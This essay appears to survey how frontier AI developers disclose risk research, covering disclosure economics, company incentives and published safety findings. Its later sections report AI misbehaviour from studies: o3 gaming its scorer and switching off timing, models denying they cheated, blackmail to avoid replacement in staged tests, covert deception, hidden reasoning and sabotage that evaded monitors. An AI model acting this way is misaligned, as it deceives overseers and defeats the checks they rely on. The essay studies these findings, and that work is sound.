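# Public Disclosure of Frontier AI Risk Research as a Tool of Risk Management

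## Frontier AI risk management and the documents that report on it

Frontier AI risk management means finding out how the most capable AI models could cause harm, judging how likely and serious that harm is, and reducing it. The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work. They also publish a good deal about it in research papers, test results, safety policies and accounts of things that went wrong. Public disclosure means making such evidence available to anyone, rather than sharing it confidentially with a regulator or a trusted outside expert.

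Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, points out that developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never becomes public. Publication narrows the gap, but it does not necessarily make anyone safer. It is also unclear whether disclosure can add to, or even replace, a company's internal controls (measures that prevent, detect or stop harm, such as isolating a model or vetoing its release), independent evaluation (testing by people outside the company) or binding commitments (which a company cannot simply drop when they become inconvenient).

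### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A frontier model soon loses that status to a newer model. A company that makes a frontier model is called a frontier developer.

A hazard is a property or behaviour of a model that could cause harm, such as skill at breaking into computers or a tendency to misreport finished work. A hazard is known if the developer already has evidence of it, published or not. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, so the same hazard may carry little risk in a sealed test environment but a great deal in a model with access to a company's servers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that ISO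 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk much more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities. Under that definition, a late product launch is also a risk. For AI safety they prefer the narrower sense, the probability and severity of harm to people.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. A model may have the knowledge to help someone make a pathogen but usually refuse, and a filter may block the request anyway, so testing the filter reveals little about the model's knowledge. Models also increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which Bengio and colleagues count among the main developments of 2025, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

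Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend. It differs from misuse, where the model does what a malicious person asks.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before a public release and sometimes without one. A hazard can therefore cause harm before the public knows the model exists. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes stricter isolation of the model during development and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

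### The steps of risk management

Standards divide the risk management process differently. Ziosi and colleagues adapt ISO 31000 into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with recording, reporting, monitoring and review throughout. "Risk evaluation" here means comparing a risk with what the organisation has decided to accept, not evaluating a model. A simpler version has five steps: identifying the hazard, assessing the risk, treating it, monitoring the result, and periodically reviewing the whole judgement.

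*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives a simple example of a model cheating. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program it wrote searched the scoring system for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that without doing any of the required work. It also switched off the mechanism that would have measured its true running time. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

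METR used two methods to identify such cases. When scores had no upper limit, staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. When a score could not exceed 1, another model read the transcripts and flagged suspicious runs for a person to check. METR tried both methods on a set of runs, and each missed cheating that the other caught, so the published rates may well be too low. A research post can help with this first step, mainly for people other than its publisher. A rival developer can read the transcripts and look for the same trick in its own model.

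Assessing a risk means estimating how often a behaviour occurs and how severe it is. On one set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks where the model could read the whole scoring program, and on one task it occurred in every run. Severity is harder to judge. The testers thought the cheating fairly benign, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. They worried more that training might reward scheming along with cheating. When they asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip task fitted the user's intention, it said no every time, so it had not simply misunderstood the request. The system card is the natural place to publish this assessment, because a developer can present the test results there alongside its own judgement of the risk.

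Telling the model not to cheat is the easiest treatment, but it hardly works. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute in California, reports that the model cheated in 80% of runs under the original instructions and in 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR's experiment had only twenty runs for each wording, so the rise itself means little, but the request plainly did not help. METR warns that punishing the model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating could be worse than useless, because the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Repairing the scoring program takes longer but is probably safer.

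Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that some training exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. The model then cheated in related ways in exercises outside the training set. Staff audited every exercise of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. The card explains how the habit arose in a model that Anthropic still released, which is more than most product documents offer.

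Monitoring means looking for the hazard once the model is in use. Anthropic monitors internal deployment and found the new model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Gray Swan, an outside security company, also runs a public website, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that lists how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for models measured in November 2026 include 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. A year earlier, o3 had readily admitted cheating. The tests differ too much to prove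 that models have become less likely to admit cheating, but they show that models were still cheating after the hazard had been made public.

Review means checking whether the earlier judgement still holds. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside evaluators had caught those incidents, which the company's own alignment evaluations had missed, so Anthropic looked for other gaps in its evaluations and published some of them, including limited coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents. Such a review can lead to a new risk report, a revised safety framework or a correction to an older document.

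### The kinds of document

Research papers, and the blog posts that often serve the same purpose, have the widest range of authors, including company staff, academics and outside testers. They appear when the work is ready and someone agrees to release it. A good paper explains a mechanism well enough for others to look for it. In April 2026, for instance, OpenAI published an explanation of why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. According to MIRI's summary, a program that scored answers during training gave higher marks to those that mentioned mischievous creatures, and developers then used the resulting answers to train further models. Papers normally don't give a verdict on a whole product. Outside authors also depend on the evidence that a developer shares with them. To check o3's private reasoning for signs of cheating, METR wrote a detection program and sent it to OpenAI,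 which ran it on 2,752 past queries and returned 25 cases for inspection.

Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyber capabilities, weapons risks, alignment and resistance to misuse. Its passage on training data is only a few paragraphs long and names no dataset. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Cards also include unfavorable findings, such as OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and that when instructed to, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the company's monitors detecting it. Developers can also update a card after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a list of changes to the Astra card and added results from updated alignment evaluations less than three weeks after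 the launch.

A developer writes a safety framework before the models it covers exist, and revises it periodically. The framework sets out which capabilities will require which safeguards, usually as conditional commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and restrict access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for not deploying a model, and eight give conditions for halting development. A framework contains no test results, so on its own it cannot show that the company followed it. Bengio and colleagues add that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and that there are few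 outside checks on compliance.

The risk report joins the two in an argument from capabilities, threats and safeguards to an overall level of risk for all of a company's models together. Anthropic publishes such reports regularly but not with every release. Its August 2026 report describes the position on 15 July, so it could not cover the model launched on 1 September. The system card for that model had to update the argument. The public version of the report has redactions.

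Developers usually write incident reports after an event, though outsiders sometimes do. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a set of voluntary practices for companies, suggests that a report describe the incident and cover its place and dates, the people affected, the harm, the models involved, who was responsible for the response and how the company could have avoided the incident. Near misses count as well. The weak point of these reports is their limited scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except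 where they noted it. But their remit excluded earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned repairs, so the report is not a full history of the affair.

The last document is the confidential regulatory report, which a developer gives to a public authority. The UK government suggested that companies send one before training a model, update it during training and complete it at deployment. The first version would include the planned computing power and an argument that the training run is safe enough to begin. The authority would get the full information, and the public would get a general summary. The summary would omit commercial secrets and anything that exposes a model's weaknesses or helps dangerous capabilities spread, unless publication would reduce the risk enough. This is the basic form of tiered disclosure. It protects sensitive detail,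 but nobody outside the authority can check the authority's assessment of the report.

### From GPT-2 to the first legal duties

Public disclosure of frontier AI risk research is a recent practice. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, and published what it learned along the way. In the same year, researchers at Google proposed the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses and measured performance that later developed into the system card.

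METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. Weeks later, the UK government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. The other eight faced little penalty because the commitments were voluntary.

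Legal duties began to replace some of these promises in 2025, when the European Union's AI Act started to apply to general-purpose models, and in January 2026, when a California law on safety frameworks and incident reports took effect. A month later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was too early to say in detail how the new rules would change company practice or the risks.

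## Why companies publish some findings and withhold others

The new laws on safety frameworks and incident reports do not cover most of what a company's researchers learn about a model. Whether the public hears about it depends largely on the company's own decisions and what it expects to gain or lose by publishing.

### From the research team to the public

Suppose a team finds that a model in development sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The team first has to decide whether the result is solid enough to write up. Writing takes time, and the company may already be working on the next model, so some findings are never written up because nobody gets round to it. If the team does write a draft, other departments review it. Security staff ask whether the details would help an attacker. Lawyers worry about trade secrets and how the text would sound in court. Communications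 staff consider how the press would report it. Any of them may ask for changes or a delay, and a senior manager may make the final decision. The finding may end up as a paper, a paragraph in a system card, or an internal memo that no outsider sees.

The order and strictness of these reviews differ between companies. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, describes a similar process for formal risk documents. Staff compare a worrying capability with the company's thresholds, test the model, design safeguards and review the result internally before the company chooses what to tell the public. The decision to publish also depends on the subject of the research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies can publish work on the inner mechanisms of models with few worries, but that some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished because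 attackers could learn from it how to beat the defences.

In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) traces the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company had held back work in which Google's own models did poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A wish to make Google look good does not easily explain withholding the work on OpenAI, so perhaps managers also wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a competitor.

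All of this comes from one newspaper's sources and concerns AI research in general, not safety research in particular. In the same month, DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI, so the stricter rules evidently still allowed some safety work to be published.

### Why silence should not pay

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, usually for a seller who knows more about a product than the buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave an optimistic first answer, using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude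 that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by claiming seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. Suppose ten AI developers have all tested their models for the same hazard. Those with the best results publish them. Outsiders then think less of the developers that stay silent, which gives the best of the remaining group a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst results is silent, and outsiders can infer that its results are the worst. If the industry worked like this, there would be little need for disclosure laws. Grossman's argument is stronger than this example because it holds even for a monopolist.

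Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman reports everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this result depends on the buyer being able to check both the product data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which is much harder to check.

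He also worked out that when the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to that number. Long system cards raise a similar problem, because a company can put every result somewhere in 200 pages and still choose which ones go into the summary, which is all that most people will read.

Unravelling also requires an audience that punishes silence. People who buy a bad box of apples suffer the loss themselves, so they have good reason to be suspicious. But much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who never bought it. A business customer has much more reason to ask whether a model will misreport its work than whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen.

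### Why silence pays anyway

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would change only the firm's price and not its future earnings. One of Dye's answers is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information, so they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or has nothing to report.

Suppose a model's safety is a number q between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest and every value is equally likely. The company has test evidence of q with probability p. Outsiders know p but can't tell whether this particular company has evidence. If the company publishes, it must tell the truth, and outsiders value the model at q. If it stays silent, they value the model at the average q among all silent companies. The company wants the highest possible valuation.

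The best policy is to publish every result above some threshold t and withhold every result below it, a rule that *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives for a more general model. A company whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so t has to equal the average quality of the silent companies. These consist of a share 1 − p that have no evidence, with an average quality of 1/2, and a share p × t that have evidence below the threshold, with an average of t/2. Therefore:

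t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a company holds evidence (p) | It withholds results below (t) | Chance that a company is hiding a result (p × t) | Share of silent companies that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 50% |
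| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 90% |

A company with a poor result can stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish it from companies that have no evidence. Those companies' models are of average quality, which raises outsiders' estimate of the whole silent group. As p rises, fewer companies lack evidence, so outsiders become more suspicious of silence and companies disclose the better of the results they had been hiding. At p = 1, every company has evidence and Grossman's result holds again.

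Proof that a company ran tests is useful even if it reveals nothing about the results. An outside body might confirm, for example, that a developer tested a model for sabotage in a given month. For that model and that hazard, p, the probability that the developer has findings, becomes 1, so having nothing to report can no longer explain its silence. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors have some chance of finding out whether a firm has received information. The higher that chance, the lower the threshold below which the firm stays silent.

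In the table, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the range of withheld results by about 40%, but the overall chance that a company is hiding something hardly changes, because more companies have evidence to hide. The results that stay hidden are also the worst ones, which matter most for safety. Outsiders therefore gain little from believing that big developers usually test their models, and need to be almost certain that a particular test was run.

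Outsiders' knowledge that a company has safety evidence may not be enough to get it published promptly if the company can promise to publish later. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with safety information was "forthcoming". A week after first receiving that answer, Fortune still found no card. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch. The simple theory ignores timing and treats a late report as either published or hidden, but a report is much less useful if it arrives after customers have chosen a product.

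Publishing can also harm a company directly, for instance by revealing a trade secret or a security weakness. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this harm as a cost that the company knows and outsiders can only guess at. The model includes several older ones as special cases. In the model, companies disclose more when the cost is lower or when outsiders are more uncertain about the quality of what they are judging. But when the cost is low or that uncertainty is high, more uncertainty about the cost itself makes disclosure less likely. Both kinds of uncertainty exist in AI. Outsiders know little about how safe a new model is, which should favour openness, but they also can't judge whether "we can't share this for security reasons" is a real reason or an excuse.

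### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law that forces companies to publish what they know about their products' risks can discourage them from testing for those risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that do not know how harmful their products are and can pay to find out. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Compulsory disclosure means it must publish the bad results too, which makes a test worth less to the firm, so fewer firms test.

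In the numerical example, suppose a company's reward equals the quality that outsiders expect. Under a duty to disclose, outsiders know that a silent company has not tested, so it gets the average of 0.5. A company that tests gets its true quality, which is also 0.5 on average. Testing does not raise its expected reward, so a company with no other reason to test would save the money.

Without the duty, and with p at 0.5, an untested company gets only 0.41, because outsiders suspect it of hiding something. A tested company gets the higher of its true quality and 0.41, which averages 0.59. The test is now worth about 0.17. Polinsky and Shavell's own model is less extreme, because a company that knows its risk can set a better price. It therefore gains something from testing under either rule, but less when disclosure is compulsory.

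They conclude that either rule can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers all the information that exists, but firms may collect more if disclosure is voluntary. The extra information that reaches the public is good news, which helps by leading some people to buy a safe product they would otherwise have avoided. That benefit seems too small to justify giving up full disclosure when a hazard could kill many people.

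The model also omits a major reason AI developers test, which is to find problems they can fix. Its firms learn how harmful a product is but don't repair it. A developer that finds its AI system cheating can change the training, so it would keep testing under a disclosure law. I expect the law would mainly discourage tests for obscure hazards, where a bad result would be embarrassing and there is no known fix.

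Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control which tests firms run. Existing rules control testing only in part. American bicycle makers, for instance, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A duty to disclose therefore works better alongside a duty to test, although companies may then run the required tests and little else. Enforcement also depends on someone being able to find out what a firm knows. In the model, the state can do this and a private auditor cannot, because the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

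### Other ways to manage information

Real companies have more options than the companies in these models, which can only choose whether to test and whether to publish. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall sort these options into four practices, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. A company can influence what research is done and how, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust them, and avoid acknowledging the risk at all.

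The first practice, not studying a hazard at all, leaves the least trace because there is no draft for lawyers to stop. It need not involve any intent to conceal, since a smaller staff with less time will find fewer problems, whatever the reason for the cuts. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August of that year, and that the company had given its staff nine days to test the GPT-4o model before launch. In October, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for much more capable AI, and moved its members elsewhere.

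A dispute over OpenAI's economic research concerns the withholding of findings. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the economics team, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on WIRED's reporting, reports that he had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left. According to Gizmodo, the team, under chief economist Aaron Chatterji, had recently published findings on how much time AI saves the average worker.

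OpenAI's chief strategy officer answered in a message to staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a reasonable aim for a company but a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because the worst problems often have no solution. The accusation comes from a few departing employees and unnamed sources. It also concerns jobs and the economy, so it is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats research on dangerous models.

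Leaving out who paid the authors can change how far people trust a finding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen authors of one article on AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Wording matters too. A Reuters report cited in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) described documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. A paper edited this way may contain every result and still leave readers less worried than the results justify.

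Refusing to acknowledge a risk is the hardest practice to prove, because a company can honestly disagree with its own researchers about what a result means. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in 2026, but only after outsiders had caught the incidents, so the increase is weak evidence of what the company would have acknowledged unprompted.

### The tobacco comparison

The usual comparison is with the tobacco industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* compares the way large technology companies fund academic research with the way tobacco companies once did. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also makes the comparison, and argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in obscuring the evidence so that it can deny risks and delay action. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and Bergstrom (2025) cite a history of the tobacco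 industry's research on second-hand smoke from 1929 to 1972, and a 2025 news report in which employees accused Meta of suppressing research on child safety.

The comparison with tobacco companies is useful as a list of methods to watch for, but it has serious limits as a description of frontier AI companies. Tobacco companies publicly disputed that their product was dangerous, while leading AI developers say openly that theirs could be catastrophic and publish test results that support this. Historians can also show what tobacco companies knew, because lawsuits forced the release of millions of internal documents. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the public case rests on former employees and anonymous sources. This may be because there is less to find, or only because no court has yet forced the companies to hand it over.

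The AI case could be worse than the tobacco case in one respect, because nobody outside a company can study a model it has not released. Independent doctors studied smokers without needing a cigarette maker's permission.

### What an outside count shows

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure openness across the industry in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other people build products, so the term covers more than frontier models. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on a 100-point scale. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. They asked companies to report on their own practices, but collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies could clarify their practices before the scores became final.

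The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Among companies that also appeared in 2024, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Part of the drop may be because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

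The index covers much more than hazards, including data sources and energy use, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that it has told the public more about dangerous capabilities than Anthropic has. Companies tend to publish their risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

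Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, clustered in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If unravelling were at work, silence would hurt these companies, and they would be trying to disclose more than each other.

The other result is more encouraging. In 2024, when the researchers first required companies to submit reports, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They were evidently willing to share much that they had never bothered to publish. Companies therefore sometimes withhold information only out of inertia, and a specific question from an outsider can prompt them to release it.

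### Unreleased models and closed-door research

The index scored each company's flagship model, and system cards normally appear with a release, so neither reveals much about models that stay inside the company. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described debates over whether such models could ever be safe to release, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or shown them a misleading version of it. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

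OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it cannot establish how dangerous the models are. It does show that many people with inside knowledge believe the companies hold worrying evidence. If the companies keep their best models for internal use, as some insiders propose, those models will not have the public release that normally prompts a system card.

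Even so, companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. Details of a successful attack help attackers, and methods for supervising a model can also help make it more capable, so a company may not want to share them with less careful rivals. But when a company withholds a safety method for commercial reasons, rivals that never hear of it cannot use it, which leaves the rest of the industry less safe than it could be. Research teams at different companies may also spend months on the same problem without knowing it, and academics may repeat work that a company finished a year earlier.

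Sharing findings among companies is a possible compromise. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) runs such information-sharing, and its recommendations stress that these channels need a precise scope. A company may well agree to tell its competitors about a flaw that it would not disclose to the press. This could prevent duplicated work and spread fixes quickly. But it doesn't help customers, legislators or independent researchers, who still can't tell whether a silent company has evidence.

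### Why companies publish anyway

Given all these reasons for silence, it needs explaining why companies publish as much as they do. Disclosure can draw criticism. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in a test and might contact the authorities about a user's wrongdoing, many news articles treated this as a scandal about Claude. Rivals that had published nothing similar escaped the criticism, whereas in Grossman's model readers would have held their silence against them.

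Companies publish research partly to recruit, because researchers build their careers on papers and many will not work where they can't publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in 2024, though he accepted that a company needs some. His departure does not prove that restrictions damage hiring, but it shows that they can contribute to the loss of experienced staff.

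Reputation matters most to companies whose customers ask questions. In the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers or to both. Business buyers have staff who read documentation, and these buyers may themselves have to answer to regulators. Outside testing adds to the pressure to disclose, because if a security company or a government institute is likely to find a flaw, the developer may prefer to announce it first and explain what it has done about it.

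Publication also gives a company influence over policy. Companies wrote voluntary safety frameworks before laws required them, and the early frameworks helped shape those laws. In 2026 OpenAI published its chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, which chief executive Sam Altman called the most important thing the company had published in a while. Such a proposal may be sincere and still benefit the company, because the limits would also apply to its competitors.

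Sincere concern is also a motive, though it is hard to measure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important aim of all three leading AI companies when they began, and that the values of staff and leaders may produce more safety research than commercial incentives alone would. Findings that hurt the publisher are better evidence of sincere concern than mission statements are. For example, OpenAI admitted that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected by its monitors, which is hard to explain as advertising.

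## What published research shows about known hazards

Published findings about hazards can support four different claims: that researchers can produce a behaviour, that it occurs in real use at some rate, that it causes harm, and that a fix works. Many findings are easy to misread because readers can mistake one of these claims for another. For example, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected describes what the model can do when instructed to, but a hurried reader may think it describes what the model does in real use.

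One recorded run is enough to prove that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions) can delete files its user wanted to keep. Estimating how often this happens requires many real sessions and a reliable way of spotting the deletions in them. Showing harm requires finding somebody who lost something that mattered and had no backup. To show that a fix works, the developer has to compare the agent before and after it, under conditions close enough to real use for the improvement to carry over. A behaviour that researchers produce easily may never occur in practice, and a very rare one may do more damage than a common one.

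### Misconduct in staged tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers had 16 models from Anthropic and other companies work in simulated firms, then put them under pressure. Under enough pressure, leading models took harmful actions to reach their goals or keep themselves running, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025).

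The scenario that drew the most press attention had already appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In the set-up, which Willison quotes in the blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, the model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. According to the later study, the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models.

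These results show only that researchers can produce blackmail in a test. The percentage of blackmail attempts depends on how the researchers wrote the emails, so it doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails real users. The number of models that attempted blackmail is more informative. If only Claude had done it, the natural explanation would be a quirk of Anthropic's training. Similar results across developers suggest a shared cause.

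OpenAI's study with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, went further by trying a fix. It examined scheming, in which a model pretends to obey while secretly pursuing other aims. Because nobody can measure scheming directly, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The study found such behavior in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

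The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. One rule required the models to treat any doubtful case as a violation. Separate researchers built the final tests so that they would not just repeat the training exercises. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

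The 13% comes from situations that researchers designed to bring out covert behaviour, so it is not the rate at which o3 deceived its users. OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, where a typical deception is claiming to have improved a user's code without having done so. In these conversations, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. Even the 31.4% probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the set includes prompts that might draw out deception. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly, because the methods differ, and says that it does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. Still, the second result, a fall of a little more than half, is more relevant to everyday use.

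The corrective training made the models more aware of tests, which may also account for some of the thirtyfold drop in covert actions. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed reasoning about a possible test from a model's written thoughts, and fell when they inserted such reasoning.

The experiment was also fairly easy, as a researcher explained in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. Nobody had told or trained the models to resist the correction, unlike in earlier work on "sleeper agents". The fix therefore works in tests on models that do not resist it, though OpenAI says rare but serious failures remain.

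In November 2025 Anthropic and Redwood Research published a study of how reward hacking spreads. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarizes the study's finding that models that learned to trick the scoring program while training on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. METR had judged o3's cheating fairly benign in itself, but if cheating spreads to other conduct, a faulty scoring program matters much more than the spoiled task would suggest.

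The proposed remedy, called inoculation, is to tell the model during training that the trick is acceptable in this exercise. Using it then no longer breaks a rule, and the hope is that the model has no rule-breaking to generalise from. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the method sounds insane but thinks that it is sound and that something similar holds for people. However, thezvi doubts that it would work fully on a sufficiently advanced AI.

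This study is closer to practice than the blackmail scenario because its training tasks came from Anthropic's real production process, but that also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried the idea outside a company's production system and released their code and some of the resulting models. The "(Some)" in their title suggests that readers shouldn't expect the full effect, but anyone can now examine it without Anthropic's help. Neither study reports how often the effect occurs in products that people use.

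### Misconduct in real use

Developers have to monitor their models in use to learn how often hazardous behavior occurs. In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from an automated monitor that reviews its own coding agents' activity inside the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

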